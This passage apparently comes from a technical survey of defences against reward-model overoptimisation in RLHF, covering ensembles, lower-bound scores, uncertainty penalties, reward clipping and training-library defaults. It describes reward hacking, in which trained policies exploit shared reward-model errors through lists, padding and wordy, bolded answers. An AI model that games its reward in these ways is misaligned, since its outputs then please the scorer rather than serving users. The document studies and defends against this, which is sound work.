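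Even perfect coverage doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose every model in the ensemble overrates the same fault, so an exploit with a true quality of 0 scores 5.0 with an uncertainty of only 0.3. Once such exploits make up more than a tenth of the calibration sample, a 90% bound needs a multiplier of about 16.7. The exploit's lower bound is then 0, which matches its true quality. But the good response that scored 2.0, also with an uncertainty of 0.3, gets a lower bound of −3.0, so the exploit still ranks 3 points higher. Recalibration can correct how much is subtracted from the scores, but correcting their order requires a better uncertainty estimate.

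Distance from familiar responses is one candidate, because it doesn't require the models to disagree. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compress each response into a vector inside the reward model. They then measure its Mahalanobis distance from the vectors of the initial policy's responses, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where those responses vary little. Exploits were outliers in their tests, so the researchers penalise distant responses during training. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in their theoretical model. The square root in Liu and colleagues' bound is a similar distance, which grows when a response's features point in directions that the preference data rarely covered. A distance penalty still misses faults that are common in the initial policy's responses, such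 as padding, because those responses define what counts as familiar.

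## Experiments with lower-bound scores

The earliest experiments with lower-bound scores estimated uncertainty from disagreement among the models in an ensemble. Later ones tested estimates that need less compute, or signs of uncertainty that remain when every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake.

### Early results with ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the mean of the five scores,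 the lowest score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score never declined under either pessimistic rule, but it did decline under the plain mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30% in final gold score with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the gold score has no natural zero, so the win rates below are more useful. They show how often the gold model scored the ensemble's result higher than a single reward model's when the labels were noisy.

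| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes from averaging, and the variance penalty adds only 1.5 to 3.6 points. Under PPO the penalty adds 7 to 8 points, about twice the standard deviation across the five single-model opponents. PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, towards outputs on which the reward models disagree more. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty.

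Under PPO without a KL penalty, pessimism reduced the decline in gold score compared with a single reward model but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline with either pessimistic rule. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

The variance penalty in the table used $\lambda = 0.5$. Hahami and colleagues' formula sets $\lambda$ at $1/(2\beta)$, which is 50 when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.01. The experiments therefore support a penalty about a hundredth as strong as the derivation implies. Within the range that Coste and colleagues tried, the exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference.

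### When every model makes the same mistake

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion with more varied ensembles. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles like Coste and colleagues', whose members differed only in fine-tuning. People provided the preference labels for two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. During reward-model training, they pushed the sum of the scores for the two responses in each preference pair towards zero, so that the members' scores shared a zero point.

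The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. A standard accuracy test therefore wouldn't show how differently two reward models behave once a policy optimises against them.

The two automatic judges were a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, a language model prompted to compare responses. According to the T5 judge, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% if the models shared their pretraining and to 90% if they did not. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean made little further difference, and the plain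 mean was usually the best method or close to it.

Under reinforcement learning, the T5 judge's scores eventually fell for many single models and some ensembles. They fell least often for ensembles with varied pretraining. PaLM 2 detected more exploitation than the T5 judge, probably because the T5 judge had learned some of the reward models' errors from the same data. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can therefore overestimate how well a defence works.

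The researchers also looked for particular exploits by hand. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of responses in the preference data contained lists, but training raised this to about 50%, both with the full ensemble and with three of its members used individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

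The ensemble missed these exploits because its models shared the errors that the policy exploited. If list formatting adds 1.5 points to every model's score, the spread stays the same and the lower bound rises by 1.5, whatever the multiplier. Optimising the lower bound can steer the policy towards shared errors, because the lower bound penalises only errors that differ between models.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into regions where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same problem with other uncertainty estimates that ignore distance from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout.

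The difference between the two studies may partly come from the labels. Human labels can give the models a common bias, for instance if annotators slightly prefer longer summaries, whereas randomly flipped labels don't because they favour no particular kind of response.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one, and giving each member different pretraining requires pretraining five language models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one network with three output layers, or heads, and takes the lowest of the three scores as the reward. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model, the gold score under PPO was similar to that of a full ensemble of three. The multi-head model needed only one pass through the preference data,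 while each member of the full ensemble trained for three.

This comparison was an easier test than it looks. Coste and colleagues found that going from three members to four noticeably improved results, and that adding more helped little. Ahmed and colleagues chose three because they read that work as finding no benefit from four or five. The 6.7-billion-parameter gold model also came from the same OPT family as the proxies, so it may have shared some of their errors.

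Heads on a shared network can differ only a little in their scores. If the network represents an exploit and a good answer in nearly the same way, every head receives nearly the same input for both. LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights added throughout a frozen network, allow more variety with a moderate increase in resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles reduced reward hacking more than linear heads did. Averaging the members' weights into a single model requires even less computation at scoring time, and it performed moderately well in Fu and colleagues' tests, but the merged model gives only one score per answer, so there is no spread to subtract.

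AdvPO, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, does not use an ensemble. As Ahmed and colleagues describe it, the method makes a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty in the reward model's last layer, then trains the policy against the worst-case reward within the resulting range. Like Liu and colleagues' bound, it treats the network's features as known and only the final weights as uncertain. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such estimates reflect the limited number of preference pairs but not the uncertainty in the features, which depend on pretraining. Their results suggest that uncertainty in the features matters, since varying the pretraining gave the better ensembles.

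*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also uses several heads, but each predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The mean from the most confident head serves as the nominal reward. Training maximises a weighted average of an objective based on this nominal reward and one based on the worst case over a set of reward functions. The researchers argue that using the worst case alone gives mediocre policies and depends too much on which reward functions are in the set.

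The worst case in Yan and colleagues' method, as written, is milder than taking the lowest score for each response, because it is the lowest average across reward functions. Suppose one reward function scores two equally common responses at 4 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 4. Each function gives the policy an average of 2, so the worst average is 2, whereas the lowest score for each response is 0. In experiments starting from Llama 3 8B, they report better results than standard RLHF on several benchmarks and more stable long runs. Using the most confident head as the nominal reward is a weakness because a head can be confidently wrong about an exploit.

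### Subtracting a margin or shrinking the update

Pan and colleagues' method, UARM (June 2026), doesn't subtract anything from the score. It uses the width of a calibrated interval to shrink a response's GRPO advantage. If $\mu$ is the mean score of the group, $s_i^2$ is the noise variance estimated from response $i$'s interval, and $v$ is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, the new advantage is

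$$\tilde A_i = \frac{v}{v + s_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

The first factor is near 1 for a response with little uncertainty and near 0 for one with a lot. It is never negative, so an overrated response's advantage stays positive. In Pan and colleagues' illustration, a user asks for a brief tip. A wordy response full of bold text scores 20, a good one scores 8 and the group's mean is 9. These figures and the reported advantages imply that the other two responses scored about 5.5 and 2.5. Suppose the wordy response has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the other three each have 1.

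| Method | Wordy response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO advantage | 1.66 | −0.15 |
| Advantage with UARM's weights | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Advantage after subtracting 1.64 standard deviations | −0.04 | 1.38 |

UARM greatly reduces how strongly training favours the wordy response, but it still makes the good response less likely because the group's mean includes the inflated score at full weight. Subtracting a margin lowers the wordy response's score to 3.6 and the good response's to 6.4, so the good response scores highest of the four.

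One very uncertain response can also nearly cancel the update for its whole group. If the wordy response's noise standard deviation were above about 13, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the scores. The method would then set $v$ to a tiny positive number, and all four advantages would shrink to almost zero. The published formula makes this more likely because it overestimates the noise variance by a factor of four. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but under the assumed normal distribution that width is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations.

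The same property would help when nearly all of a group's scores have reached a cap. UARM would shrink the large advantages that ordinary GRPO gives to trivial differences, because those differences are small compared with the noise.

The experiments tested whether UARM can identify which of the reward model's predictions are reliable. Each method predicted the ratings in three public datasets and selected the half of the test responses for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. The table shows $R^2$ on that half, measured against the datasets' own ratings, which in UltraFeedback come from a language model.

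| Uncertainty estimate | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, beating an ensemble by a wide margin but the strongest alternative only slightly. However, a method can score well on this measure either by predicting ratings accurately or by identifying which of its predictions are wrong. The measure also doesn't show how often the 90% intervals contained the true rating.

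Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no GRPO runs. They leave online training to future work and warn that calibration may become less reliable as the policy changes. The results support the uncertainty estimate on ordinary data, but do not show whether the weights protect a policy during training.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise distance from familiar responses, as Miao and colleagues do, but estimate it with a second network. A reinforcement learning technique called curiosity rewards an agent for reaching states that such a network predicts badly. Their method, caution, does the reverse:

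1. Sample responses from the policy to ordinary training prompts.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the hidden state (the internal vector) at one layer.
3. Train a smaller network to predict that hidden state from the prompt and response.
4. For each new candidate, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from its score, then choose the candidate with the highest result.

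The small network predicts well on responses like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones. The experiment tested this with best-of-n sampling from Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 512 candidates per question. A response counted as correct if its final answer passed an exact check, so neither people nor another model had to rate the responses. The small network trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

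| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered nearly 10 points at 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with the number of candidates, although their table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. More surprisingly, the reward model contributed little. Choosing the most typical response without using the score was only 0.8 points worse on GSM8K and clearly better on the two harder sets.

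Part of the benefit probably comes from answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. The researchers suggest that the method scored it as unusual because its final answer was not in the required format. A short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. Preferring typical responses is a good rule when correct answers share a format, but it is less clear that it would help with essays or advice, where the best response may be unusual.

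The penalty worked better when the small network predicted the reward model's own hidden states than when it predicted those of a random network. Accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.0% with the reward model's states and at most 74.9% with the random network's. A more powerful predictor had about half the prediction error of a light one, but gave final accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2% instead of 81.3% to 82.2%, because it could also predict unusual responses.

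Yu and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions in a simplified linear model, that caution's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. The penalty has no stated coverage level, so the penalised score is pessimistic but not a calibrated lower bound. The experiments also use this score only to select among responses. A policy trained against it could learn to write responses that the small network scores as familiar but the reward model overrates.

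### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PET, a method that makes the reward model itself pessimistic, so training needs no separate uncertainty estimate. PET starts with an ordinary reward model. At each step it draws up to 128 candidate responses to a prompt and finds the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers that response's score relative to a reference response, while the usual preference loss keeps the model consistent with the human labels. This lowers high scores that the preference data don't support.

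The experiments tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. Another language model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged each summary against one written by a person. The table shows the results of PPO with each reward model.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
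| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PET prevented the collapse seen with the ordinary reward model. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning removed the worst exploits. But the best PET policy was only 0.6 points better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and it was more than ten times as far from the reference policy. In direct comparisons with six alternatives, its responses won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

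PET gained more in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The same language model labelled the preference pairs and judged the results, so it defined true quality exactly. PET with PPO reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO and 95.0% for DPO. The researchers deliberately cut the dataset to about a quarter of its usual size. A smaller dataset makes reward-model errors more likely and may favour a pessimistic method.

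In best-of-n sampling of summaries, PET raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 candidates, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128. The win rate with the ordinary reward model had not started to decline within this range, so preventing a decline can't explain the improvement. PET may have made the reward model better at ranking its own top candidates.

Xu and colleagues prove that the selected policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. Their bound on the shortfall contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2/(4\sqrt N)$, where rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and $N$ is the number of comparisons. With $R = 5$ and 100,000 comparisons, this factor alone is about 18, which exceeds the largest possible difference in reward, 10. The theorem describes how the error shrinks with more data, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything at realistic dataset sizes.

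### What pessimism costs

Most of these methods need more computation at some stage. A full ensemble scores each response several times. Caution needs a forward pass through its small network, but can reuse hidden states that the reward model has already computed. PET needs extra computation during reward-model training, when it generates many candidates per prompt, but afterwards scoring a response takes no more computation than with a single model.

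Calibration also uses up labels. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of their training data for it, and the labels must be ratings, which are harder to collect than preferences. The loss of training data may matter little. If the gain from optimisation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, going from 100,000 labels to 80,000 lowers the gain by about 1%. Uncalibrated methods also need some labels, to choose the strength of the penalty. Coste and colleagues chose theirs by gold score. In Yu and colleagues' tests, increasing the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 raised final accuracy from 72.5% to 81.0%, which a developer could not have known without correct answers.

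Lower-bound scores penalise good responses that look uncertain, and this is their hardest drawback to measure. PET's results hint at it. The win rate with both PET and a KL penalty was 36.0%, lower than with either alone, so the two forms of caution together held the policy back. Developers could measure the problem directly by collecting the responses whose rank falls most under the uncertainty penalty and having people rate them. If many are good, the margin is too large or the uncertainty estimate is reacting to style.

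### Lower bounds together with clipping

None of the experiments reported above combines a lower-bound score with reward clipping or compares the two. Coste and colleagues list a clipping range of 0.2 among their settings, but this appears to be PPO's own clipping, which doesn't change the reward.

If developers combine clipping with lower-bound scores, they should compute the lower bound first and clip it afterwards. Suppose five reward models score an exploit 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12, and the cap is 1.64. Clipping each score first turns all five into 1.64, which removes the disagreement and gives the exploit the highest possible reward. Computing the lower bound first gives a mean of 6.6 minus 1.64 times a standard deviation of 3.97, or about 0.1, which is well below the cap. The percentile bounds should then come from the lower-bound scores of reference responses, since raw scores are on a different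 scale.

A direct test would need four runs from the same starting policy, each with its own tuned KL coefficient: one with raw scores, one with a percentile cap, one with a lower bound and one with both. The judge should not be trained on the same preference data as the reward models, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that such a judge misses some of the exploitation.

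## What training libraries and published recipes do

Most developers who train with PPO use an open training library, and its options determine which defences need only a setting change and which need new code. The libraries examined here let users clip scores at fixed limits and scale them by a mean and a standard deviation. None of the options described below accepts a percentile or subtracts a margin for uncertainty.

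### Clipping options and their defaults

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, used to have more controls than it has now. In version 0.11.4, from late 2024, its *PPO Trainer* could divide scores by their standard deviation, subtract their mean and clip the result, with all three steps off by default. According to the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face added them to make training more stable, following Zheng and colleagues' advice. The example configuration there clips scores more than 0.5 standard deviations from the mean, which would affect 62% of normally distributed scores. The mean and standard deviation are running values, so the bounds move with the policy, as they did in the clip that failed in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

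By version 1.9.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library, in 2026, the *PPO Trainer* had moved to the experimental section and no longer had the reward clip. TRL still offers one in its trainer for RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a method without a critic that compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt.

OpenRLHF, another open library, clips by default. So do two older projects, Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat and CarperAI's trlX, both popular in 2023.

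| Library | Option that limits scores | Default limit | Scaling options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.4, PPO | `score_clip` | None | `use_score_scaling`, `use_score_norm`, `whiten_rewards`, all off |
| TRL 1.9.0, PPO | None | None | `whiten_rewards`, off |
| TRL 1.9.0, RLOO | `reward_clip_range` | None | `normalize_advantages`, off |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | `--reward.clip_range` | −10 to 10 | `--reward.normalize_enable`, must be switched on |
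| DeepSpeed-Chat | `clip_reward_value` | −5 to 5 | None in the reward function |
| trlX | `cliprange_reward` | −10 to 10 | `scale_reward`, off |

According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the limit of 10 applies to raw rewards, so its effect depends on the reward model. For the largest of Huang and colleagues' reward models, 10 is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean score on validation data, which would be the 99.7th percentile if the scores were normally distributed. For their 2.8-billion-parameter model, it is 6.7 standard deviations above, and almost no ordinary response would reach it. The effect also depends on the arbitrary choice of zero, because shifting the largest model's scores to average 0 would put the limit 5.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.7. The limit is irrelevant in OpenRLHF's default example, which trains on mathematics problems with an answer checker,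 because such a checker typically gives 0 or 1.

DeepSpeed-Chat clips the score before adding it to the KL penalty of the last token, which is the right order for RLHF. CZH-THU quotes the code in *Compute_rewards in PPO*, a GitHub issue about another line of the same function.

Of these libraries, trlX comes closest to frozen bounds. One setting of `scale_reward` divides all scores by the standard deviation of the scores in the first batch, which the policy generates before any training. trlX then clips the scaled scores. Lowering `cliprange_reward` from 10 to 1.64 would put the cap at the 95th percentile of the starting scores if they were normal and centred on zero. But trlX does not subtract the mean, so developers would have to centre the scores themselves.

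### What scaling does and leaves alone

Mean-and-variance scaling, like min-max scaling, preserves an outlier's lead over the other responses. The blog post *ppo norm* (2023) points out that normalising with a fixed mean and standard deviation only multiplies the score by one number and adds another, so a developer can get the same effect by changing other settings. Dividing by a standard deviation of 1.9, as in Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, makes a KL coefficient of 0.05 act like one of 0.096.

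The one scaling step that remains in TRL's PPO trainer, whitening, comes later in the calculation. Huang and colleagues trace it to OpenAI's 2019 code. Whitening subtracts the mean of all token rewards in a minibatch, divides by their standard deviation and then adds the mean back. These rewards already include the KL penalty, so whitening doesn't change the balance between score and penalty.

Whitening can also penalise each extra token. Suppose every response has 50 tokens and a score of 3, and the KL penalty is negligible. The token rewards then have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Whitening raises the last token's reward from 3 to about 7.1 and lowers every other token's from 0 to −0.08. If whitening excludes the padding after a response, longer responses receive more of these negative rewards. This may be one reason why Huang and colleagues' models wrote shorter summaries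 with whitening. The judge preferred those summaries less often.

The source code of verl (version 0.5, 2025), a library for large-scale reinforcement learning, computes the returns before it standardises the advantages. The critic therefore trains on returns in which any extreme score keeps its full size.

A fixed reward limit can matter a lot in TRL's RLOO trainer, which does not standardise advantages by default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives two responses per prompt as the default, so each response's advantage is its own reward minus the other's. If an exploit scores 12 and an ordinary response 0.5, their advantages are 11.5 and −11.5. Setting `reward_clip_range` to −1.5 and 1.5 clips the exploit's reward to 1.5, which reduces the advantages to 1 and −1. The same page warns that in older versions an option called `normalize_reward` always normalised advantages, despite its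 name, so it is worth checking what the code did with a setting before copying it from an old recipe.

For GRPO, both libraries can turn off division by the group's standard deviation, with `scale_rewards` in TRL and `algorithm.norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` in verl. TRL can also subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which would help when most of a group has reached a cap. In the earlier group with seven scores of 1.5 and one of 1.4, a batch standard deviation of 0.5 would shrink the lowest response's advantage from −2.65 to −0.175.

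PPO's objective has no lower limit when the advantage is negative. OpenRLHF's `--actor.dual_clip` option adds one at a multiple of the advantage, typically 3 times. Because this limit scales with the advantage, it does not replace a limit on the score.

### Defaults that a score defence has to work with

TRL 0.11.4 adjusted the KL coefficient during training by default to target a divergence of 6 nats. When scores are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues worry most about this kind of control. TRL's current PPO trainer uses a constant coefficient of 0.05, and OpenRLHF adapts the coefficient only if the user sets a target.

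OpenRLHF can also penalise responses that reach the length limit. A negative value of `--reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` replaces the reward, while a value between 0 and 1 multiplies it. Multiplication works for rewards of 0 and 1, but it can raise negative scores from a reward model. With a coefficient of 0.5, a cut-off response that scores −4 would get −2.

Hugging Face advises users to check that the score minus the KL penalty keeps rising, as a sign that training is working as intended. This quantity also rose in Huang and colleagues' two exploited runs, so users need a separate judge to tell whether quality is improving.

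PPO can produce good results without reward clipping. Hugging Face tested its current PPO trainer without it, using a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o mini preferred the model's summaries 64.7% of the time after PPO, compared with 33.0% before.

### Adding percentile bounds or a lower bound

Developers can implement both defences in the custom reward functions that these libraries accept. In TRL, a reward function receives the prompts, the responses and any extra columns in the dataset. A developer can therefore calculate a floor and a cap for each prompt before training, store them as two columns, and clip each score inside the function. The function can also log the share of responses at the cap, which shows when the policy's scores have risen beyond the range the bounds were set for.

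In OpenRLHF, `--reward.remote_url` takes the path to a Python file or the address of a server that returns rewards. Custom clipping code there would have to run the reward model itself first. The built-in limits should be wider than the percentile bounds, since otherwise the default limit of 10 could clip rewards that a percentile cap of 12 would allow. Scripts written for older versions also need new option names. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists `--reward_clip_range` as the former name of `--reward.clip_range`, and the old form no longer works.

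TRL can average an ensemble without custom code. It accepts a list of reward models and weights, so five models with weights of 0.2 each give the ensemble's mean score. TRL does not calculate the spread of the scores, so a lower bound needs one custom function that runs all five models, shifts their scores to a common zero and subtracts the chosen multiple of their standard deviation from the mean.

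In *Reward Model reward value range*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, one user mentions rescaling rewards by a minimum and maximum estimated from samples, but doubts that it works well. A respondent recommends standardising instead. A sampled maximum is a poor bound because it depends on a single response and tends to rise with the sample size, whereas a percentile stabilises as the sample grows.

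### The fixed limit's origin in Atari games

Fixed reward limits became common through work on video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a network on seven games whose scores differed greatly in scale. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the errors that drove learning, so one learning rate could work for all the games. The researchers acknowledged that it also removed the difference between large and small rewards.

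Some general-purpose software still follows this convention. In *PPO.train incorrect result*, a thread on the Ray project's forum, a user had built a test environment that gave a reward of 9 per step, but the reported total equalled the number of steps. A respondent traced this to the `clip_rewards` setting, which keeps only the sign of each reward.

In the Atari work, a game's score was the true objective and 1,000 points were worth more than 10, so clipping discarded correct information to make training easier. Dividing each game's rewards by their typical size could have served the same purpose. In RLHF, a developer usually trains with one reward model at a time and can adjust the learning rate to suit its scale. The reason for clipping in RLHF is that an unusually high score may be wrong, and dividing by a standard deviation does not remove the error.

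Clipping also has different side effects in games than in language-model training. An Atari agent collects many rewards in one game, so clipping each reward does not limit the total and can reverse the ranking of two strategies. If rewards are clipped at 1, a strategy that earns 100 points once gets a total of 1, while one that earns 1 point twice gets 2. A language model usually gets a single score for the whole response, so clipping limits the total and never reverses a ranking.

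### What developers disclose

Published recipes seldom show how much any one step contributed, because each recipe changes many things at once. Frontier laboratories also publish few details about how they process reward-model scores, so a report that doesn't mention clipping is weak evidence that the developers didn't use it.

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A response's reward was its safety score if the prompt might elicit unsafe content or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. Both scores had passed through a sigmoid, so they lay between 0 and 1. Before PPO, Meta reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, $\log\big(s/(1-s)\big)$, whitened the result and then subtracted the KL penalty.

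Unlike a cap, the logit step widens the gaps between high scores. Scores of 0.98 and 0.998 are almost equal, but their logits are 3.9 and 6.2. Fu and colleagues' method applies a sigmoid to flatten such differences. Meta said it whitened the scores for stability and to balance them properly with the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Meta also repeatedly collected new preference data with its latest models to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed.

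Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance also distrusted high scores, but they changed the prompts instead of the rewards. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added five million prompts to the original one million and found no improvement. Test scores peaked at about step 3,500 and then fell. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant equal quality. About 90% of the new prompts got scores above 0.5. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the reference answers, and that exploitation became more frequent and more severe as the score rose.

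A cap at 0.5 would have given the same reward on all of those prompts. The researchers instead kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, since these were harder for the model and less open to exploitation. They normalised scores within each domain before selecting prompts, because mathematics and creative writing had different score distributions. They also began training with programming and mathematics, where they could check responses with tests or known answers. Training with both changes scored 1.1 points higher on an internal test set than PPO on the original prompts.

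Shen and colleagues also observed that RLHF did only about as well as best-of-5 sampling, which draws five responses from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model ranks highest. Best-of-5 sampling makes no response more than five times as likely, while a per-prompt cap at the 95th percentile allows a response to become 20 times as likely, so such a cap might not have prevented a gain of this size.

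DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, according to the extended version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. In the earlier steps, the model learned mainly from rule-based rewards, such as checks of final answers. DeepSeek found that more steps with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking. Limiting these steps restricts how far the policy can move towards an exploit, much as a KL penalty does, but the reward model still gives the exploit the same score.

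Google comes closest to disclosing a defence based on several reward models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among its sources of reward for reinforcement learning. Weight averaging merges several models into one, so there is no spread of scores from which to calculate a lower bound.
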